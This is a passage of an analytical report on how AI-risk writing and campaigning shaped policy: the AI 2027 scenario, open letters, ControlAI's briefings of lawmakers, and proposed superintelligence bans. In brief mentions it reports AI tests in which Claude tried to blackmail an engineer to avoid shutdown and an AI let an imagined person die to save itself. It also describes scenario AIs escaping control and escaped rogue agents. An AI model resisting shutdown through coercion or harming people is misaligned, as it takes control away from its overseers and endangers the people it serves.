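Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast in May 2025 and Vance soon afterwards. Vance told him that he was worried about AI and had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. He also thought the Catholic Church was better equipped than the government to provide moral leadership on AI.

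Axios' *First look* later repeated that Vance read the scenario, as did Rodriguez and Cox when they introduced the team's 2026 work. Neither account adds evidence, so neither independently confirms that he read it.

Vance's remark somewhat supports the claim that AI 2027 made him more worried. But he was talking to an interviewer who had just featured its author, and he might have been worried anyway. A record of his private comments about AI before April 2025 would be more useful, if one existed.

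The claim that the scenario changed what the administration did has less support. In February 2025, before AI 2027 came out, Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In July, after he had read the scenario, the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. The plan proposed testing the most capable models for national security risks and funding research on how to control AI. Those proposals fit the scenario, but scientists and companies had recommended both for years.

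In process tracing, Vance's remark resembles the earlier example of an official who says he has read a group's work, which barely raised the probability of influence. Better evidence could be hard to find even if the influence was real. AI 2027 contained no draft rules, so researchers cannot look for its wording in the July plan. They also can't easily use preference attainment, because the authors deliberately did not say what they wanted the government to do.

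### What members said at the June hearing

On 25 June 2025 a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing about AI. Transformer's article *Washington is waking up to AGI* described it as a sign that lawmakers were finally paying serious attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. The article said the members showed a degree of "situational awareness" that would have been unthinkable a few months before. That phrase is also Aschenbrenner's title, but it is common military jargon, so the match is little evidence of what anyone had read.

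Some members did raise questions central to AI 2027. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that do their own research and development. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China might lose control of its systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of three witnesses, distinguished the familiar commercial and military race with China from a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time".

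However, nobody in the transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), named AI 2027, *Situational Awareness* or any other scenario forecast. Members and witnesses gave other sources for their concern:

- Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from the film *The Matrix* and displayed a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. He then announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act.
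- Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. He had read about it in a newsletter by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the witnesses.
- Krishnamoorthi asked Clark about another test, in which an AI let an imaginary person die to save itself.
- Beall referred to warnings from Nobel and Turing Award winners.

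The absence of scenarios from the transcript is only weak evidence against their influence, because politicians seldom explain where a question came from. The transcript also omits the witnesses' written statements and the answers they promised to send later. The evidence that Anthropic's experiments got members' attention is much stronger, because members described the experiments.

Clark also told the committee that powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. A member could therefore have learned a timetable much like AI 2027's from a company's testimony, without reading the scenario. The two timetables may also share a source, because Kokotajlo and Clark had both worked at OpenAI. Briefing notes from members' offices could help distinguish between these explanations.

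### A film and a president's diary

Even a private record may not settle the question. On 10 October 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys the area around Lawrence, Kansas. ABC broadcast it the next month to about 100 million people. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was very effective and left him "greatly depressed". A diary entry from the time is better evidence of his reaction than an interview would be, because he had less reason to please anyone.

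Reagan gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The political scientist Beth Fischer has argued that the film contributed to his change of approach. But within weeks of seeing it, he had also received a briefing on American plans for nuclear war and learned that a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet leaders. Other scholars point out that Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years and that he could not get a treaty until Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to sign one.

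Reagan's diary fits more than one account of the film's influence. He concluded that America had to prevent nuclear war and also needed a deterrent, and new American missiles arrived in Europe that November as planned. The film clearly upset him, but it may have mainly strengthened views he already held. For Vance, researchers have a remark in an interview and only a few years of later decisions to compare it with.

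### Why a story can seem more likely than it is

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. A reader who finds every step convincing may wrongly conclude that the story will probably come true. AI 2027 has many more than five steps, and the chance that everything in it happens in the stated months is tiny.

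Experts also make the mistake of judging a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, even though a suspension that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

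Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* (2020) adds the problem of anchoring, in which someone's first estimate of a risk becomes the basis for all their later ones. Anchoring is more likely when officials plan around a single scenario. Some futurists try to avoid misjudging probability by asking how bad an outcome would be instead of how likely it is. According to Brookings, this helps with some biases but leaves many others.

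The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* accepts much of this. It calls anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario, and acknowledges that people consider events more likely when they can easily picture them. It also admits that stories express uncertainty poorly, since no novelist would write that the government nationalised AI "with 38% probability".

Defenders of scenarios reply that a story illustrates a whole class of outcomes. An official does not have to believe in OpenBrain's 6–4 vote to worry that some company will keep using a system it can't control. If ten mutually exclusive paths led to that result and each had a 3 per cent chance, the result would have a 30 per cent chance. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a danger because one version of it is unlikely. But a single scenario describes only one of the ten paths, and readers would need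 other evidence for the remaining nine.

Writing several scenarios helps with this. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five scenarios, each with two endings, that differ in how fast AI develops and whether one organisation dominates it. Officials can also take part, as they did in the day-long exercise behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which the Canadian think tank ran in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. The organisers called the findings preliminary, but civil servants who help to run an exercise can test the assumptions that matter to them, whereas Vance could only accept or reject the ones Kokotajlo had chosen.

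A scenario can also help find gaps in a policy, even if it is unlikely to come true. In a later story, the AI Futures team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. The team realised that much of the technology each side would need to check on the other did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which changed their view of what governments should do first.

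The team also used AI 2027 to show the limits of making companies legally liable for harm. In that scenario, OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control, or shut it down and lose its lead to China. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. The team accepts that liability could work well in a different scenario, in which criminals misuse AI and courts still exist to award damages. Because of the same anchoring problem, an official who tested liability law only against AI 2027 might wrongly reject it.

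### Whether readers learned only about a race

Some critics fear that AI 2027 left officials more determined to beat China but no more cautious. Vance's answer about a pause is consistent with that fear. Parts of the story could also encourage this reaction. China steals a model and has a spy inside OpenBrain, and a two-month lead makes any delay look dangerous. Even in the slowdown ending, one of the first steps is to combine America's AI projects. An official could reasonably read all this as a case for tighter security and stricter export controls.

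The reply to this criticism is that AI 2027 depicts the race as a disaster. In the race ending, China's leader offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause development, and most of the American public supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. The Americans win the race, and their own AI kills them. A later article by the AI Futures Project on testing policies quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks what a country that got AGI a year before China would do with that year.

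This is convincing about the story's intended message, but it doesn't show what officials learned. Vance worried that China would refuse to pause, whereas in the story Washington refuses. He may have thought that part unrealistic, or it may have made little impression on him.

AI 2027 probably did not create JD Vance's fear of China, since he had warned about authoritarian governments' use of AI in his Paris speech two months before it appeared. The House committee was set up to deal with competition with China, and it subtitled its June hearing "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". More likely, readers who already believed in a race found more reasons for it in the story. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning officials to read either AI 2027 or an argument without a story, then asking them about both export controls and a pause.

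### The cost of putting a date in the title

When they published AI 2027, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later. Kokotajlo has said that his median was 2028 and that Lifland's, as he remembered it, was 2030 or 2032. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less would call 2027 the most likely year, but could still expect AGI to come later.

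Few people would learn this from the title or from retellings such as the popular video. One reader told Kokotajlo that many others had also taken the number as a confident prediction, and that, for better or worse, it was what the team had become known for.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The team added a note about modal years to the website. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out, treated the change as a retreat in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, was angry and felt misled.

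Krishnan's reaction is some of the best evidence that the title did harm, because it shows that at least one official with influence over AI policy had noticed the date and held the revision against the authors. His opinion on policy may not have changed, though, because he had come to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that now helps fund the campaign for light regulation.

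Marcus also made a much larger claim, that American policy and a good part of the economy had been rebuilt around the belief that AGI was imminent. He thought AI 2027 had contributed by giving AI companies free marketing, and that Washington had adopted its talking points. But AI 2027's own introduction notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, so officials and investors could have got the idea from them. Critics of a scenario can overestimate its influence as easily as its supporters can, because criticizing a harmful document seems more important if it was also influential.

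Early in 2026 the forecasters compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that the measurable trends had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and judged most of its other predictions to be on track. If that pace continued, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, which would move the date from March 2027 to around March 2028. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they had published enough dates and numbers for anyone else to repeat the comparison.

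In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts again, this time moving them more than a year earlier, partly because the length of the tasks that AI could complete was growing faster than they had assumed. This made Marcus's headline look premature, though the new dates were still later than those in the scenario. An adviser who had stopped taking the scenario seriously in November would have had good reason to reconsider it in April, but revisions on a forecaster's blog get much less attention than a title.

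Forecasters who get the date right might not gain lasting influence either. Another reader of the blog compared the AI 2027 team to Peter Schiff, an investment broker who warned about the American housing bubble from 2006. Television networks often invited him on after the crash, but stopped when people decided that his remedies, such as a return to the gold standard, were crankish. The reader feared the same for AI forecasters because no respected institution vouches for them, and AI 2027 had not been peer reviewed. Kokotajlo replied that eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were already saying the risks were real, and that gaining prestige was not his greatest strength.

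### A plan for 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the team thinks governments should do. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI self-improvement and check each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. According to Rodriguez and Cox, people use the time to learn how to make AI systems pursue the goals they want, to spread the technology's power widely and to keep the changes reversible.

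Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about everything except their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their safety work. Under his proposal, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and be able to see one another's work.

The plan had a cautious reception. Axios pointed to a gridlocked Congress, tension with China and a Trump administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety. The authors did not expect much from officials either, but Kokotajlo said it was still worth recommending the right policy, "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Neither Axios nor Rodriguez and Cox named an official who supported the plan. The new title, like the old one, risks being misread, because people who remember 2027 may take 2040 for another postponed prediction rather than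 the date the authors want.

The influence of this plan will be easier to measure than that of AI 2027, because its authors have said what they want. If the United States and China ever negotiate a slowdown, researchers can compare the terms with those in the plan and check whether officials used it to draft them. They will also have to consider the attack on Hugging Face, which became public in the same month and gave officials a separate reason to slow down.

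## Open letters, private briefings and drafted bills

When Kokotajlo's team published its plan for 2040, it had not secured support from any officials. Campaigners seeking a particular decision usually try to gather supporters first, and an open letter is the quickest way to show that support. Letters about AI are advocacy, but much of their influence comes from the scientists who sign them. Those scientists can end up endorsing claims outside their expertise. A specialist in neural networks may know better than most people whether AI could become uncontrollable, but not whether governments could enforce a pause.

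### What the letters demanded

| Date and organiser | Demand | Some signatories | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, Future of Life Institute | Laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments should impose a moratorium if they refuse | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk | None imposed a moratorium |
| May 2023, Center for AI Safety | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Britain announced a summit on AI safety eight days later |
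| October 2025, Future of Life Institute | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice | None adopted a ban, but British and American legislators proposed one in September 2026 |

The May 2023 statement is a single sentence and proposes no policy. This made it easy to sign, even for executives whose companies were building the technology, but it also left officials free to respond almost however they liked. The October 2025 demand for a ban on superintelligence is much more definite. Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* stresses the political range of the demand's signatories, from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Miotti founded and runs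 ControlAI, which campaigns for the same ban.

*Cheat sheet*, a page of talking points for campaigners, reports more than 695 signatories for the May 2023 statement and more than 136,000 for the October 2025 one, but cites no source for either figure. The figures are not comparable because the Center for AI Safety listed scientists and other notable people on the first, while the Future of Life Institute let any member of the public sign the second.

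Other campaigners have continued to use the May 2023 statement in their lobbying. For example, ControlAI later asked British parliamentarians to sign a text that opens with the claim that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction to be a global priority. ControlAI also used the text to demand binding regulation, which some of the statement's original signatories may not have wanted.

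### Whether the letters led to the Bletchley summit

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, who was then prime minister, hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The extinction statement had appeared just before he announced it, which makes it tempting to credit the statement with the summit. The order of events in 2023 makes this less convincing:

- **14 March:** OpenAI released GPT-4.
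- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter.
- **17 April:** Twelve members of the European Parliament asked President Biden and the head of the European Commission to call a global summit on powerful AI. They thought parts of the pause letter were alarmist but agreed with its core message.
- **19–21 May:** Sunak raised AI at the G7 summit in Japan.
- **24 May:** He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The joint account of the meeting said they had discussed existential threats.
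- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement.
- **7 June:** Sunak announced the summit.

The extinction statement cannot explain why Sunak became interested in the subject, because he was already discussing it with other leaders and the companies, as he said when he responded to the statement the next day. Officials had probably started planning the summit by then too, since eight days is very little time to think of one and win American support for it.

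The pause letter is a better candidate because it came before all of these meetings. The European legislators' reply shows that politicians read it and that some wanted a summit because of it. But their reply was not addressed to Sunak, and the pause letter was a reaction to GPT-4, which it named in its demand. Sunak could also have seen what ChatGPT and GPT-4 did without the letter. He had his own reason to want a summit, since he hoped to make Britain a leader in AI safety. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said after the summit that the country had "demonstrated its convening power", according to the committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions*.

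The best evidence for the letters' influence is a speech Sunak gave a week before the summit. He quoted the extinction statement, then told people not to lose sleep over the risk. The quotation could have been symbolic, added by a speechwriter to justify plans already made. But Sunak could have held a summit about jobs or deepfakes instead, and the statement gave him a respectable reason to discuss loss of control. It seems most likely that the new models and the company heads made him want to act, and that the letters had some influence on which dangers he emphasised. Downing Street minutes from April and May 2023 could show whether this is right.

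The letters may have influenced the summit, but they did not lead to a law. The government's planned legislation, set out in the King's Speech the week after the summit, included no AI bill, although Clark's committee had asked for one in August.

### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI approaches legislators one at a time. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes how she and her colleagues did this in Britain. They had no contacts in Parliament when they began in late 2024, so they wrote to as many members as they could and asked for meetings. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them to staff alone. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35 per cent. Most of the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

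ControlAI asked the politicians to sign its statement on extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation. When García Martínez showed it to some MPs and their staff beforehand, they told her nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and some members signed without a briefing.

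A signature was meant to lead to further action. After one parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask what they could do, she began suggesting next steps earlier in the conversation. Supporters later called for a ban in debates and newspaper articles, questioned ministers, and sponsored an amendment and a bill.

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses. About 48.5 per cent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The data come from ControlAI. The assessment's two authors belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare this as a conflict of interest.

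A conversion rate of about one in two is high for such an alarming message, but it applies only to politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored the email. Even if the rate held for all of the roughly 160 meetings, it would produce only about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the supporters probably signed in some other way. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, a post from within ControlAI, says that the group had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and that 112 supported it, which a reader could easily mistake for a success rate of three in four.

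A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* counted only 35 MPs among those 112 signatories. By May, about 46 MPs had signed, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons. The text they signed also asked for less than its first line suggests. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", so Labour MPs who signed were asking the government to keep that promise.

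ControlAI's campaign gained supporters more slowly after December 2025, judging by its published totals, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The campaign passed 100 supporters that December, after about a year, or around eight a month. It then took five months to reach 125, or about five a month, and in August its *Superintelligent AI* page still listed "over 125". The campaign may have approached the most sympathetic members first, or its staff may have spent more of their time on legislation. The totals are rounded, though, and the speeches and questions García Martínez describes could have become more frequent even as signatures slowed.

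lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and called it one of the fastest. Dividing the totals by the length of each campaign gives a less impressive result:

| Campaign | Supporters | Length | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians, 93 of them at Westminster | 16 months | 7.8 (5.8 at Westminster) |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | 3.7 |
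| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

ControlAI had only about three people briefing parliamentarians in Britain, fewer than the Big Ask. But Zero Hour had one or two and the People's Pledge three to five, so their rates per person were similar to ControlAI's. ControlAI also had a harder subject, because it was almost unknown in Parliament when the campaign started, while the other three campaigns took up familiar causes. The Big Ask also needed less from each MP, because it counted signatures on a parliamentary motion, which commit MPs to little.

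García Martínez names two other causes of the growing interest. Parliamentarians had come to doubt that existing law was adequate because of deepfakes, especially sexual ones, and they could see AI changing everyday life. Emails from the public seem to have mattered less. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, but the assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to these emails.

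The campaign also had little access to the government, which largely controls which bills become law in Britain. Most of the people ControlAI had persuaded were outside government. Official records list at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ControlAI deliberately focused on ordinary parliamentarians and says it also briefed the prime minister's office.

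### The same method in Canada

ControlAI's Canadian campaign is newer than its British one and has reached a larger share of the national parliament. ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators, over a quarter of the total, in just over nine months. Its website listed more than 30 Canadian supporters in August 2026, about one for every four people briefed. Some supporters may have signed without a briefing and others may sign later, so this ratio is not a conversion rate like the British one.

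According to AI Governance Tracker, Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of his party, the Bloc Québécois, so the number of supporters depends on whether he is counted as one or as about twenty. The other signatories include Liberals, Conservatives and independent senators.

Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) says the group's work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The public record confirms that ControlAI got access to the committees. In a House of Commons of Canada transcript, ControlAI co-founder Gabriel Alfour called extinction the most urgent problem AI poses. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness recommended that Canada recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and start negotiating a ban.

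The committees would probably have heard less about superintelligence if nobody had briefed their members on it, though they might have held hearings on AI anyway, since parliamentary committees often study new technology. The witnesses also included people from the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which share ControlAI's concerns. This is reasonable evidence of influence on the agenda, but it would be much stronger if a committee member said who had suggested the subject. Canada has not adopted the ban.

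### A campaign group's bill in the House of Commons

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who took ControlAI's proposals furthest in Britain, had supported a ban for some time. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, December 2025), he wrote that he had recently signed an open letter calling for an international prohibition. His description fits the October 2025 statement. The letter may have helped persuade him, or it may have let him express a view he already held.

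In March 2026 Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. The amendment, which he had drafted with ControlAI's help, would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported it. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says it could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. Members of the House of Lords proposed similar powers later in the year, but the government rejected them. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq (2026).

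ControlAI then drafted a whole bill. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* says that Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, supported the drafting and that lawmakers who backed the campaign would soon introduce the bill. Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. Anyone who developed such a system could face a large fine or prison. The government would have to seek a worldwide ban and to monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to superintelligence.

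The definition avoids comparing machine and human intelligence, but it would still be difficult to apply, because a regulator would have to judge what a system could do before anyone had finished building it. Regulation would therefore depend mainly on the rules on precursors, which would affect companies that had no intention of building superintelligence.

Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The signatories also wanted Burnham to pursue an international agreement when Britain took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

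Jacob Coxon's resignation had dominated the news that week, and Miotti presents the letter as part of the response to it. Coxon's warning probably made the letter easier to sign, but it cannot have prompted the bill, which ControlAI had already published. The letter had fewer signatories than the 93 supporters ControlAI had at Westminster in May. Some of those supporters may have been willing to ask for regulation but not a ban, and others may not have replied in time.

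### What a private member's bill can do

The government said it would not support Sobel's bill, which made it very unlikely to pass. It was a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by a legislator who is not a minister. The House of Commons sets aside a few Fridays a year for these bills, and the MPs who win an annual ballot get first claim on the time. Sobel instead used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new law. Bills introduced this way come after the ballot bills, and if no time is left for debate, a single MP can block one by objecting.

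The Commons was due to consider the bill again on Friday 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that it would not get much further, and it does not appear to have advanced since.

A few private members' bills have changed the country, usually because the government wanted them to pass or at least gave them extra time. The Abortion Act 1967 passed this way. More often, an MP uses such a bill to publicise an issue and make ministers state a position, and ministers may later introduce their own bill. The best precedent is the Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law that began in May 2005. The government announced its own bill 18 months later, and Parliament passed it in 2008.

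By that standard, Sobel's bill had achieved something within a day. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks, though it may have been exploring them before the bill.

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* names ControlAI as the source of the bill, and ControlAI published the draft itself, so the origin of the wording is documented. This is the matching draft from the earlier example of process tracing, and the dates show that ControlAI did not copy its draft from the bill. ControlAI also had some influence on the agenda, because this was the first bill to ban superintelligence, although other MPs had already asked for AI legislation. Parliament has not adopted anything, so ControlAI has had no influence on adoption.

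On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always remain in control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes his plan to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The compact would have four "guardrails":

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
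- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The plan uses the G20, the forum that Sobel and the 70 parliamentarians had suggested. Sobel had already written in July that AI safety must be part of the G20 presidency. But a prime minister who wanted an international agreement in 2027 would have thought of the G20 anyway, so the match is weak evidence of influence. None of the four guardrails is a ban.

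Burnham had other reasons to act. He said he had talked to the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories, and he asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. The government also believed that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

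Burnham might prefer to credit his own institute rather than a campaign group whose bill he had refused to support. But the institute had direct access to him just before the decision, and ControlAI is not known to have had any. The campaign may have helped earlier by making it normal for MPs to talk about superintelligence, but the escaped AI agents of July did that too.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

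Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes further than the British bill, in late September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and bar companies from training or modifying advanced AI systems, or releasing new ones, until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. "Advanced" generally means any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the European Union also uses to identify its highest-risk general models.

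The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most mental tasks and AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", and a board of AI experts would advise a new department, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. The bill would also direct American policy towards international agreements and export controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

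ControlAI could have influenced this bill. Its American staff had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by May, and Miotti says it later shared a draft bill with offices in both parties. However, the draft he describes would ban superintelligence while letting other AI development continue, whereas Sanders and Casar want to pause all advanced AI. Their definition also compares AI with human abilities, unlike the British one.

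Miotti welcomed the American bill in the same article but did not claim that ControlAI had written any of it. He would have had every reason to say so if it had, and he did call the British bill ControlAI's own. The simplest explanation is that Sanders and Casar wrote their own text with a similar goal. ControlAI may still have given their staff the idea, or made it seem less strange. Comparing ControlAI's American draft with the bill, using the text-matching methods described earlier, would help settle this.

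Neither chamber has voted on the bill. It went to one committee in each and will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who joined Casar in introducing it, wants her party to make a pause and a ban its priority on the first day of the new Congress. A member would have to reintroduce the bill, and the president could still veto it.

In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed three "serious" bills on the most advanced AI, and did not include the ban. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce that could block dangerous models. The bill Hashim et al. considered strongest, a draft of the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican co-sponsor. It would let a government testing body limit how fast companies' models improve and require human oversight, which could in effect stop companies from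 fully automating AI research.

The Sanders and Casar bill could have helped these proposals through what sociologists call a "radical flank effect", in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. A regulator with power to block models seems mild beside prison terms and a pause on all advanced AI. But the three bills followed the same incidents as the ban did, and Lori Trahan had been working on an earlier version of one of them with a Republican. Researchers could ask the Republican co-sponsor of the SAFE AI Act whether the ban affected her decision. An extreme demand can also hurt moderate proposals if opponents use it to discredit everyone who wants regulation.

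### A group that closed

The Center for AI Policy also spoke bluntly to American officials about catastrophic risk. The post *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* describes how it promoted ambitious legislation in Washington before shutting down in 2025, and attributes the closure to hiring mistakes and to funders who demanded too much of advocates and preferred to pay for research.

The Center for AI Policy's closure is weak evidence of whether its arguments persuaded anyone, because a group can influence officials and still run out of money. García Martínez believes direct and honest briefings can change policy, and her own campaign provides some support for this. But judging the method only by ControlAI's results introduces survivorship bias, so a fair assessment would also include the Center for AI Policy and any other group whose similar meetings did not lead to a bill.

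Such meetings may still be needed. García Martínez quotes Mass_Driver, a pseudonymous Washington advocate, who estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. In December 2024 Mass_Driver met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. They could have learned this from a research paper, but García Martínez doubts that legislators with two to five staff have time to look for one.

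### How advocates disagree about strategy

Advocates who agree that AI poses an extinction risk still disagree about whom to persuade. ControlAI focuses on legislators. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* argues that the real shortage is attention, and that most think tanks worry too much about respectability and avoid subjects that seem too extreme for politicians. ControlAI's signatures show that many politicians will tolerate talk of extinction, but not that such talk works better than cautious advice on a smaller question, which may produce a little-noticed amendment.

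*Best practices already exist* also supports moving technical people into advocacy, arguing that experts already know many useful safety measures and that the main obstacle is getting anyone to adopt them. Whether adoption is the main obstacle depends partly on the measure. Companies could tighten security or report incidents without new research, but nobody can yet verify that a superintelligent system is under control, and an official may want to know that before choosing between a ban and a pause.

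Others think politicians will act only under pressure from voters. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully but do not yet consider the issue extremely important. It suggests that ordinary people could together have more influence than the AI companies, and asks readers to start by sharing their concerns with friends and colleagues. This fits the polls described earlier, but the article does not explain how to make people care more about the issue without waiting for another disaster.

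Campaigners have struggled to draw large crowds. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. The next month someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had written about existential risk and posted in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack, but it gave opponents an easy way to link protest with violence. The article suggests the movement may need a broader base to achieve its goals.

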